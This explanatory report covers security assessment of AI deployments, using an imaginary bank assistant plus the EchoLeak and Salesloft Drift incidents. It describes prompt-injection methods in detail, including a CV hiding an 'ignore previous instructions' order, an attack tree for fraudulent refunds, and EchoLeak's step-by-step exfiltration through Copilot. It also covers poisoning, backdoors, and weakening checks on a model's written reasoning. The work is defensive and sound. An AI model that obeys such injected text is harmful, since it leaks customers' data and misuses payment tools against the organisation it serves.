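# Security assessment of AI deployments: attack surfaces, model suppliers and threat-led testing

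## What is an AI deployment, and what does a security assessment of one look for?

An AI deployment is a model in use, together with the prompts, data stores, tools, accounts and outside services connected to it. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Most of what makes it useful to an organisation, and worth an attacker's time, comes from these connected parts. A security assessment looks for the points where an attacker could put something into the deployment, take something out or change how it behaves. Security specialists call these points together the attack surface.

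*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sets much the same boundary for the system, including retrieval components, memory stores, plug-ins, monitoring and human operators. This matters because the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an AI agent (a system that takes actions through tools) that can write to a database.

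US federal agencies have used "Super Intelligence" or SI for what they earlier called AI since the president signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so an ordinary chatbot counts as SI. Usage is still mixed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has retitled its 2017 topic page *Super intelligence*, but the AI Risk Management Framework keeps its old name on that page.

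### A bank's assistant, part by part

An imaginary bank's customer service department runs an assistant that reads customer e-mail, looks up the bank's policy documents, answers the customer and, if a refund seems due, prepares one for a clerk to approve. The assistant uses a model that the bank rents from an outside supplier. The bank's software reaches the model through a gateway library, which is open-source code that puts requests into the form the supplier expects.

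Suppose a customer e-mails the bank to say it has charged a card fee twice. The mailbox that receives the e-mail is the assistant's user interface. In other deployments, the interface might be a chat window or a phone line. A mailbox is unusually open because anyone who knows the address can write to it, customer or not.

The bank's software places the message after a system prompt, the standing instructions that the bank wrote about the assistant's job, its tone and when a refund is appropriate. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), notes that attackers try to extract these instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise designers to assume that someone will succeed, and so to keep passwords and private data out of the prompt.

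Both texts then go through the gateway library to the model. The key to the bank's account with the supplier also passes through the library, so the library deserves more attention than its size suggests. This model is hosted, meaning it stays on the supplier's machines, and the bank knows little beyond what goes in and what comes out. An organisation can instead download a model's files and run them itself. That keeps customer data in house and lets engineers examine the files, but the organisation must then guard them, because anyone who can alter the files can alter the model's behaviour.

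In this case the model's first output is a search query. Software runs the query against the bank's policy library and returns the closest passages, here the page on card fees. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Many deployments run the search before they call the model. Either way, the passages go into the prompt, alongside the system prompt and the e-mail. RAG lets the bank, and anyone else with write access to a policy document, change the assistant's answers by editing that document, without retraining the model.

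The deployment also includes tools, which are functions in ordinary software that the model can call by writing a request in a set format. The relevant one here enters a draft refund in the payment system, where a clerk approves or declines it. The result of the call goes back to the model as further text, and the model continues from there. Vassilev and colleagues treat this loop of output, action and new input as the defining feature of an agent. Hostile text can hijack an agent through the same loop.

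When the case closes, the software stores a short note in the assistant's memory to give it context for the customer's next e-mail. A false note will mislead the assistant in every later case that uses it. If the software failed to keep customers' notes separate, it would put one customer's note into another customer's prompt.

Finally, an assessment looks at the logs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C suggests that operators may need to record the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Failed calls are of particular interest because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang would also record the identifiers of retrieved documents, human approvals and the model version. A log this complete contains everything customers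 wrote, so it is also part of the attack surface.

The bank owns the mailbox, system prompt, policy library, refund tool, memory and logs. It chooses which version of the gateway library to install, but outsiders write the code. The supplier owns the model, and strangers send the e-mails.

### Why a language model is harder to assess than other software

With a language model, it is difficult for an assessor to tell commands from data, repeat a test and get the same result, or read the source code when in doubt, all of which are usually possible with ordinary software.

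When the model drafts its answer to the complaint about the card fee, it receives the system prompt, the customer's words and the policy passage as one run of text. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from information. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an order in the CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow it even though the CV was supplied only as data to score.

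This is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text in, and indirect when the text is in content that the model reads, such as a document, a web page or a tool result. At the bank, staff run the assistant and it processes the e-mail as content, so an injection by e-mail is indirect. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use a related term, jailbreaking, for attempts to make a model break its safety rules. An attacker may use prompt injection for this, but may also use it to get at a customer's data or the refund tool.

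Vassilev and colleagues compare the underlying flaw to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website passes an attacker's text to its database as a command. David C agrees about the flaw but considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests a cure. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database cannot run data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Developers can train models to give priority to the designer's instructions, or mark the untrusted passages, and these measures lower the odds of a successful attack. David C expects that none of them will remove the flaw completely, and warns especially against filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording an attack.

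An assessor should therefore assume that some injection will get through, and ask what the model could do next. David C says the worst case is equivalent to giving the attacker the model's tools directly. He passes on a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive but quite restrictive. A customer can ask for a refund but cannot enter one in the payment system, so on a strict reading the bank's assistant should not be able to enter one either. The bank has kept the tool and has a clerk review the refunds, a safeguard that depends on the clerk paying attention.

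Test results can also be hard to repeat. In most deployments, the model chooses each token partly at random, to a degree that developers adjust through a setting called temperature. The same e-mail may therefore get a correct answer on one attempt and an unwarranted refund on another, so an assessor learns very little from a single failed attack. It is more useful to repeat the attack and report a success rate, such as three in two hundred attempts. That rate applies only to one version of the model with one system prompt, and the supplier of a hosted model may change the version.

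The assessor can't settle the matter by reading the code either. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, and no line among them deals with refunds. Anthropic builds such models, and its *Transformer Circuits Thread* research page says that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Its interpretability team long aimed to understand those mechanisms fully, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. That is promising for the companies that hold the models, but the bank can't see inside a hosted one. It could ask for the model's written reasoning and read that, though this check seems to be getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better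 than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning.

This opacity helps hide two further kinds of attack. One is data poisoning, which means tampering with training or reference data to change a model's behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for training data, while Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also apply it to retrieved documents, memories and tool descriptions. The wider sense suits a deployment better, because someone who plants a false page in the bank's policy library changes the assistant's answers without needing access to the model.

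A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. In a model, that trigger can be a single word or phrase, and one way to plant the backdoor is to poison the training data. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so it can pass the standard tests and still fail when the attacker chooses. Ordinary programs can also contain backdoors. The bank's gateway library could have one, but a reviewer can look for it in the source code.

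### What the assessor looks for

Security work has long sorted harm under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the scheme carries over to AI fairly well.

Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people who have a right to it. The bank's assistant would breach confidentiality if an injected e-mail led it to include another customer's case notes in its answer. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay correct and free of tampering. An attacker would violate it by slipping a sentence into the policy on card fees that makes the assistant draft refunds the bank does not owe. Availability means that the service works when people need it. Someone could flood the mailbox with very long messages, each of which sets off searches and calls to the model, until customers wait for hours or the bank cannot afford the supplier's bill. Running up the bill in this way is called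 denial of wallet.

Vassilev and colleagues add a category for generative AI, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the limits that the owner placed on the system. For example, a person who talks the bank's assistant into writing a fraudulent letter may do the bank no direct harm, because the victim is whoever receives the letter. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang go further and list safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and "agency control", which means that a model cannot exceed the user's intent, the privileges of its tools or the organisation's policy. These categories overlap a good deal with the older ones, but agency control is still useful in assessing an agent because it covers what the assistant may do as well as what it may reveal.

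The assessor also needs to know what an attacker can reach. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control of training data, access to send queries, control of the resources a model reads while in use, and control of the model itself. At the bank, any stranger with an e-mail address controls one of the resources the model reads, and an employee who edits policy pages controls another. Controlling the model would require an intruder or a dishonest insider at the supplier. An attack-surface map shows who holds which of these powers at each point in the deployment.

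### Four kinds of test

The word "test" covers several exercises that differ in cost, secrecy and purpose.

| Test | Who knows about it | What the testers attack | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | The technical staff who run it | Installed software and its settings, by automatic comparison with known flaws | Does any component have a flaw that is already public? |
| Penetration test | The system's owners, and often its defenders | An agreed system, within limits of time and resources | Can a skilled attacker get past the security features, and how far? |
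| AI red-teaming | The team that builds or runs the AI system | The model and the software around it, largely through hostile inputs | What harmful or unforeseen behaviour can an adversary bring out? |
| Threat-led penetration test | A small control team; the defenders do not know | Live systems behind the firm's critical functions | Could the firm detect and withstand its most likely adversaries? |

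A scan is inexpensive enough for the bank to run every night. It would flag an old version of the gateway library that has a published flaw. It would not detect that an e-mail can steer the model, because that weakness isn't tied to a particular software version.

A penetration test needs human testers. The control text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* calls for testers with demonstrable skills whose work goes beyond automated scanning. According to NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing*, most such tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access together than any one does alone. At the bank, a tester might find a weak password on the policy library and a refund tool that accepts any account number. Each is a modest finding, but an attacker may be able to combine them to steal money if the clerk can be relied on to click.

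Vassilev and colleagues define AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. The flaws include undesirable behaviour and possible misuse as well as security holes in the narrow sense. The bank's red-teamers would write hundreds of e-mails with hidden instructions and count how many produced a bad draft. They might never touch the mail server or the payment network, so a good result would not show whether those are secure.

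The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (ECB, 2025), a guide to threat-led penetration testing, describes realistic, intelligence-led tests on live production systems. The definition in Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 (EU, 2025), part of the rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), adds that the test imitates the methods of real adversaries who pose a genuine threat to the firm. Ordinary penetration testers often attack live systems too, but a threat-led test also uses intelligence about likely attackers and is kept secret from the defenders, or blue team, so that they respond as they would to a real intrusion.

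The shared vocabulary is misleading here. The "red team" in a threat-led test attacks the firm by whatever route the chosen adversary would plausibly take, and its members may know little about language models. If a clerk's stolen password is an easier way to reach the bank's payments, they may not attack the assistant at all.

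## How is the attack surface mapped?

Mapping an attack surface means finding the places where an attacker can get into a deployment and working out where each one leads. Assessors usually start with an inventory, draw a diagram from it, and use the diagram to identify attack paths. They then rank the paths and decide where to block them. None of this requires access to the model's internals, so the bank can do it for a model it rents.

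### Inventory, diagram and boundaries

The inventory lists every AI system the organisation runs, who owns it, which model and version it uses, what it reads and what it can do. NIST's generative AI profile recommends keeping an inventory. The bank is less likely to miss its own assistant than AI inside software it bought for another purpose, such as a customer database whose vendor added automatic summaries in an update. Purchase records won't show a feature like that, so the assessor also has to read release notes, ask staff what they use and check network logs for traffic to model suppliers.

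Suppose the assessor finds such a feature in the bank's payment software. The screen where the clerk approves refunds now shows a summary of the customer's e-mail, written by a second language model. The bank meant the clerk to be an independent check on the assistant. If the clerk reads only the summary, one hostile e-mail can mislead both the clerk and the assistant.

The next step is to draw a data-flow diagram, with a box for each part of the system and an arrow for each movement of data. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, worked from such a diagram of a health-care assistant. The diagram showed a web application, a platform holding patient records, an orchestrator (software that plans tasks and calls tools), outside services such as translators, and the model itself. They checked it against STRIDE, a checklist of six types of threat: spoofing, tampering,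 repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They also identified eight security boundaries and treated every data flow across one as a possible attack route.

A trust boundary separates parts of a system that the organisation trusts to different degrees. At the bank, boundaries run between the internet and the mailbox, between the bank and the model supplier, and between the assistant and the payment system. The prompt has no internal boundary, because the model reads the bank's instructions and a stranger's e-mail as one text. The assessor therefore has to draw the boundary around the model and distrust anything it produces after reading an untrusted message.

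### Entry points, powers and assets

The assessor then lists every source of text that the model reads and who can write to each one. Invicti, a security company, quotes the current risk list of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which puts the attack surface "everywhere a model reads untrusted input, which is to say everywhere". This is a fair warning, but the assessor's list is more useful. The table also includes the bank's two outside components, through which an attacker could bring in altered code or an altered model.

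| Entry point | Who can change it | What a hostile change affects |
|---|---|---|
| Customer e-mail and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | The case in hand |
| Replies from the refund tool | The payment system, and customers who fill in its text fields | The case in hand |
| Memory notes | The assistant, on the basis of earlier e-mails | That customer's later cases |
| Policy library | Staff with editing rights | Every case that retrieves the page |
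| System prompt | The bank's developers | Every case |
| Gateway library | Outside programmers | Every case, and the key to the supplier account |
| Hosted model | The supplier | Every case |

If the refund tool's replies include the payment reference, anyone who can type a payment reference can send text to the model. This route is easy to overlook because the replies come from the bank's own payment system. Invicti warns that attackers can also hide instructions in images, audio and video, and that few deployments have defences against this. An attachment such as a photographed receipt could carry these instructions.

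The assessor records what each tool and account can do, which is often more than the organisation wants. The bank's refund tool exists to return fees, but it accepts any amount and any account number. The mailbox account can write to any address, so it could be used to send data out as well as to answer customers. The supplier key can run up a bill. OWASP recommends a principle of "least agency", which Aikido, another security company, explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The bank's assistant, for example, doesn't need to choose which account receives a refund.

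Finally, the assessor identifies the assets, which are the things an attacker wants or the bank must not lose. Here they are the refund money, customers' case notes, the accuracy of the policy library, and the bank's ability to answer its mail at a reasonable cost.

### From customer e-mail to fraudulent refund

An attack path is the sequence of steps from an entry point to an asset. An attack tree shows many paths at once. The attacker's goal is the root, and the branches show what has to happen for the attacker to reach it. Branches can be alternatives (OR), required together (AND), or required in a fixed order.

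In the tree below, the bank pays a refund it does not owe if all four numbered steps happen in order. Any one of the alternatives under a step completes that step.

1. The attacker gets an e-mail to the assistant.
   - The attacker writes as a customer.
   - The attacker writes from a customer's stolen mailbox.
2. The assistant drafts an unwarranted refund.
   - A hidden instruction in the e-mail makes the model call the refund tool.
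   - A false but otherwise ordinary complaint convinces the model.
   - A false memory note, planted by an earlier e-mail, seems to confirm the claim.
3. The draft sends the money where the attacker can collect it.
   - The refund tool accepts an account number given in the e-mail.
   - The attacker already controls the customer's own account.
4. The clerk approves the draft.
   - The clerk is busy and does not open the e-mail.
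   - The assistant's explanation is persuasive.
   - The summary in the payment software repeats the attacker's story.

The bank can do little about step 1 without closing the mailbox. One branch of step 2 is plain lying, which banks had to deal with long before language models, and a filter that looks for hidden instructions would not catch it. The refund tool could instead check the bank's ledger for two matching charges and refuse to create a draft if it finds only one. This check is ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, and it stops all three branches of step 2. A second rule, that a fee goes back only to the account that paid it, removes the first branch of step 3.

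These two rules would protect the bank more than a better-worded system prompt, but they don't cover every case. A goodwill payment for bad service has no ledger entry to check, so the clerk is still the main safeguard. For these payments, the bank should probably switch off the automatic summary or make the clerk open the original e-mail.

A chokepoint is a step that many attack paths share. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), part of the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, looked for chokepoints in attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. It classified the attackers' methods, mapped how one led to another and identified the techniques the attackers relied on. A control at a chokepoint has a good chance of stopping attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

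The refund is only one asset, and the bank needs to rank this path against the others. Someone who altered a policy page could affect hundreds of cases, but would first need a staff account. A path from an e-mail to another customer's case notes may be worse than either if the software doesn't keep each customer's notes separate. The assistant answers customers directly, so no clerk would see the reply before it went out. I expect a bank would rank that path near the top even though no refund money would be lost.

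### Scoring the paths

A team can rank five attack paths by discussion, but it needs a method to rank fifty. Nagaraja and Bahsi propose one that combines attack trees with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate flaws in ordinary software on a scale up to 10. They call their trees attack-defence trees because they also show which defence applies to which step.

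The part of CVSS that they use for each step is the exploitability score, which estimates how easy an attack is. In version 3.1 the formula is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

AV is the attack vector, or how close the attacker must get, and is 0.85 for an attack over a network. AC is attack complexity, which is 0.77 if low and 0.44 if high. PR is the level of privileges the attacker needs beforehand, which is 0.85 for none, 0.62 for an ordinary user's privileges and 0.27 for an administrator's. UI is user interaction, which is 0.85 if the attack needs no help from a legitimate user and 0.62 if it does.

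A hostile e-mail to the bank arrives over a network, needs no special conditions or privileges, and makes the assistant draft a refund without anyone's help. Its score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9, the highest the formula allows. If the attack needs a clerk to click, the last factor drops to 0.62 and the score to about 2.8.

Nagaraja and Bahsi divide each path into preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and execution, which is the attack itself. For each step, they look for a similar published flaw in a real product and use its ratings. They take the highest score where the attacker can choose between steps, because the attacker will choose the easiest, and the lowest where every step is necessary, because the hardest step limits the attacker. They include severity only at the root, where a high loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability adds 3.6 points.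 A path with an exploitability of 3.89 therefore gets a total, or base score, of 7.5 after rounding up.

Nagaraja and Bahsi's case study covers three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and cutting off access to them. Thirteen of the trees' fifteen main branches score 7.5. The other two are interception of a web session, which scores 5.9, and flooding the model with prompts, which scores 6.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they assumed an undefended system open to the network, with one kind of serious harm per goal, and that the scores are mainly for comparing defences. That is reasonable, but thirteen equal scores would do little to help a bank decide which path to fix first.

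The prompt-injection path requires an attacker to control what reaches the model, which can happen in five ways: a hijacked account, a hijacked computer, a malicious user, a stolen key or an intercepted connection. Defences are compared by cost, from 1 (a minor change of settings) to 4 (a programme across the organisation).

| Defences on the prompt-injection path | Exploitability | Base score | Cost level |
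|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protection against hijacked computers only | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protection against all five preconditions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guardrails on the prompt only | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| All five, plus human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting one precondition helps only a little, because the attacker moves to the next easiest one. Human approval in the last row adds cost without lowering the score, because the preconditions are already the hardest part of the path.

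The same rules would give the bank a different result. Its attacker needs no foothold, because the mailbox accepts e-mail from everyone, so the precondition score stays at 3.89 whatever the bank spends. Guardrails on the prompt would bring the path's score to 2.22. Adding the clerk would bring it to 1.62, whereas the human reviewer in the health-care example made no difference.

All these reductions are calculations, and nobody attacked a working assistant to check them. Nagaraja and Bahsi lower the score for a guardrail by relabelling the attack from low to high complexity, whether the filter is good or poor. One of their rules also seems mistaken. They rate the execution step as difficult when half the preconditions are easy and half are difficult. They call this choice conservative, but it is optimistic because it lowers the score, and it conflicts with their own assumption that attackers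 take the easiest route. An assessor who borrows the method would do better to rate execution by the easiest precondition.

### When an attack works only some of the time

CVSS has two settings for attack complexity but doesn't measure success rate, so a prompt injection that works half the time can get the same score as one that works once in two thousand attempts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the earlier example's rate of three in two hundred, or 1.5%, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one bad draft after 46 e-mails and a 95% chance after 200. E-mails cost almost nothing to send, so a low success rate protects the bank very little if nobody is counting the failed attempts.

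With a clerk who approves one bad draft in twenty, the attacker would need about 924 e-mails for an even chance of a payment. By then the assistant would have produced around fourteen bad drafts, and the clerk would probably have noticed that something was wrong. In CVSS, adding the clerk only changes 0.85 to 0.62, and the change would be the same for a clerk who approved everything.

These figures are invented, and real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures and may be able to practise on the same model elsewhere, while clerks become suspicious. Still, the example shows why an assessor should report the measured success rate next to the CVSS score, along with the number of attempts an attacker could make before someone intervened. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave logging and alerts out of the exploitability score, reasoning that these don't make a single successful attack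 any harder. The score therefore omits one of the best defences against an attack that needs hundreds of attempts.

They also acknowledge that CVSS 3.1 has no good way to represent an attack that inflates the supplier's bill, an agent stuck in a loop, or a leak between customers who share a system. They suggest moving to version 4.0, which has finer categories. OWASP (2025) also refers to a separate effort to build a scoring standard for AI vulnerabilities.

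### Checking the map against the catalogues

A map of the attack surface contains only what its makers thought of, so assessors compare it with public catalogues of attacks. According to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), each of the best-known catalogues covers only parts of the problem. Cisco had a reason to criticise them because it was introducing its own framework, but the criticism is largely right and is a good reason to use more than one catalogue.

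MITRE's ATLAS is the most useful framework for mapping attack paths because it follows the attacker's progress. It groups attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage) and then by technique (how they do it). MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0. EC-Council, a training and certification body, more recently counted 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies, though its technique count may include sub-techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS now has monthly releases and much more material on agents. Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds are among the contributors. Users can filter techniques by the strength of the evidence, which helps a bank avoid spending its budget on attacks that have worked only in a laboratory.

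ATLAS covers the first and last steps of the bank's attack path less fully. A stolen staff password falls mostly under ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary IT. Collecting the refund is fraud, which MITRE covers in a separate Fight Fraud Framework. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* page describes it as a shared structure for fraud and cybersecurity teams, which work in different departments at many banks.

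ATLAS is mainly about attacks, but an assessor also needs to know which controls to look for. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) links ATLAS threats to NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies generally use. It sorts the work by four system elements (environment, AI platform, AI model and AI data) and requires that at least one of them address each risk. It also includes interview questions for assessors, with answers. Its weakness for a deployment like the bank's is that it defines AI data as only the data for training and tuning. This excludes the policy library, the memory notes and the incoming e-mail, so an assessor who followed the definition literally could miss the bank's main entry points. *SAFE-AI* also dates from April 2025, before much of the ATLAS material on agents.

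OWASP publishes two lists of ten risks each. It released a new edition of the list for language-model applications in August 2026. SC Media reports that prompt injection is first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and excessive agency (giving a system more power to act than is safe) third. The other seven, in order, are the supply chain, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled use of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for text in a search), and unsafe handling of the model's output. Excessive agency was sixth in the 2025 edition. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, matched that earlier edition to CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and found a counterpart for every risk except misinformation. Much of the list should therefore be familiar to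 people who test websites.

OWASP (2026) tested the new ranking against thousands of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that relatively few recorded incidents involve prompt injection, the top entry. According to Invicti, OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that it reflects the effort that goes into defence. That may be true, but victims may also fail to recognise an injection, or attackers may have easier methods. The case for excessive agency looks firmer. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, whom OWASP quotes, says it is the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

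The other OWASP list, for agentic applications, dates from December 2025. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page in a finance-industry framework, includes entries for agent goal hijack, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and human-agent trust exploitation. The last entry is a reason for the bank to examine its clerk's role, which a purely technical review might leave out. Both lists are quick to use but give little detail on how attacks unfold. The refund path involves prompt injection, excessive agency and misplaced human trust, and neither list shows how one leads to the next. The rankings also describe applications in general, so the bank shouldn't use them as its own.

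NIST's taxonomy is the most systematic about what an attacker wants, knows and can control. It arranges attacks by type of machine learning, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues, whose 2025 edition supplied several of the definitions used so far, published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026 as Special Publication 2400-102. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index of them beside the general one. Vassilev has explained that the new index allows precise references to individual attacks and mitigations, and helps companies build tools that check compliance. A bank and its testers could use it to agree on exactly which attacks a test will cover.

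The taxonomy covers adversarial machine learning, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the deployment, such as a refund tool that accepts any account number. It is still a draft, open for comment until 18 December 2026, and entries may change before the final edition. A test plan that cites its index should therefore give the date of the version.

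## How are AI systems attacked through their integrations?

An integration connects an AI system to another system, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment tool. Attackers can send hostile text through an integration to get the model to carry out the attack. They can also steal the credentials behind the connection and bypass the model. An assessor has to check for both, because a defence against one often does not stop the other.

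### How hostile text gets data out

An attacker can use malicious text to steal data through a model only if the model also has access to private data and a channel for sending it out. Willison (2025) calls the combination of all three the "lethal trifecta".

The bank's assistant has all three: anyone can e-mail it, it can read customers' case notes, and it sends replies. If it couldn't read the case notes, a hostile e-mail could still make it write nonsense, but the nonsense would contain nothing secret. If it accepted messages only from the bank's staff, a stranger could not instruct it. If its answers appeared only on a screen inside the bank, the notes might reach the wrong employee but not the attacker, as long as the screen loaded nothing from the internet.

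This makes the danger easy to miss when different teams approve different integrations. One team connects the mailbox, another the case notes and a third the outgoing mail. Each team can review its own integration sensibly, and the bank can still end up with a system that sends out customers' confidential information on request.

An attack that aims to trigger an action needs even less. The fraudulent refund requires only hostile text and a refund tool, and the attacker doesn't need to see any private data.

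The damage an attacker can do depends on what the model's accounts are permitted to do. When a bank's assistant calls a refund tool, the payment system receives a valid request from the assistant's account, whether the call was prompted by the bank's instructions or by a stranger's e-mail. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority.

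Suppose an injected e-mail tells the assistant to copy every case note it can find into its reply, and the model complies. If the assistant's account can open only the notes of the customer who wrote, the attacker gets their own notes back. If the account can open every customer's notes, the bank has a serious data breach.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's e-mail, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can send e-mail to people who do, and Copilot's search may return that e-mail. Researchers at Aim Labs, then part of the security company Aim Security, found that a single message could make Copilot send internal data to an attacker. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the sequence, which in outline was as follows:

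1. The attacker sent an e-mail that covered many workplace topics, so that Copilot's search was likely to return part of it for an ordinary question.
2. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let the e-mail through, because the instructions seemed to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
3. An employee asked Copilot about something else. The model received the e-mail alongside internal material and followed its instruction to put the most sensitive item it could find into a web address.
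4. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it failed to recognise a less common way of writing them.
5. The address was that of an image. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee did not have to click.
6. The browser would load images only from a list of approved sites. One of these, a Microsoft Teams service, fetched other addresses on request and so passed the data to the attacker's server.

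The e-mail also contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. Earlier versions of the attack required the employee to click a link or accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site, but the researchers kept looking until they found a route that required neither. The attack is usually called "zero-click", which is accurate, but somebody still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the e-mail.

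Microsoft had several sensible safeguards in place, and the attack got past all of them. Two of the failures, the incomplete link removal and the overly broad list of allowed sites, were ordinary web-security mistakes. A penetration tester with no knowledge of language models could have found them, but probably would not have seen why they mattered.

Ravia calls the central flaw an "LLM scope violation", a new term for untrusted content making a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The argument for the new term is that defenders need precise categories to build precise defences. Willison sees less novelty and describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He seems right about the technique, but EchoLeak stood out for the size of the affected product and how little the victim had to do. Aim Labs had developed a guardrail against scope violations,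 which gave it a commercial interest in the new category.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own side, so customers had nothing to install. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and Aim Labs knew of none. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is accurate in that the product was in use, although no theft is known.

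As far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. An organisation could still have limited the loss by restricting which files Copilot could search, since the attack could take only data that reached the model.

The bank's assistant is more exposed than Copilot was in one respect, because it is meant to reply to strangers. Copilot answered only employees, so the researchers had to work hard to get data out of it. An attacker targeting the bank's assistant could skip the last three steps and read the stolen notes in the reply.

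### The Salesloft Drift breach

Drift, a product of the software company Salesloft, powers AI chatbots on corporate websites. Many of its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of sales, accounts and support cases. These connections generally use OAuth, a standard that lets one service act inside another without the user's password. The user approves the connection once, and the service receives a token that grants access until it expires or someone revokes it.

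Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to MWE's client alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. In August they used the tokens to steal data from Salesforce instances. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, the original advisory from Google's threat intelligence group, say the data thefts began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August.

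The intruders queried each victim's Salesforce records, including its users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, and exported large amounts of data. They then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google judged that their main aim was to collect such credentials, because each one might give access to another system. The intruders deleted their query jobs, but the logs remained.

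On 9 August an intruder also used some of the stolen tokens to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues describe as a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, all of which their owners had connected to Drift. In its advisory of 26 August, Google passed on Salesloft's assurance that customers who didn't use the Salesforce connection were unaffected. On 28 August Google announced the e-mail access and advised Drift customers to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially compromised.

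Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. In a notice that day, Salesloft reported a security issue and asked customers to reconnect, but didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens (KrebsOnSecurity, 2025). A customer who followed the notice would have closed the route into Salesforce without knowing that the passwords in its support cases also needed changing.

Google's Austin Larsen told the news site CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected and that the intruders had automated the theft with a script, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. Even if only a fraction of those organisations had data stolen, the harm would be far larger than any known from EchoLeak.

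Salesforce accepted the intruders' requests as coming from Drift, so they had no need to talk to the chatbot. The attack did not involve fooling a model or exploiting a flaw in Salesforce. A red team could have sent the chatbot thousands of hostile prompts without finding this risk.

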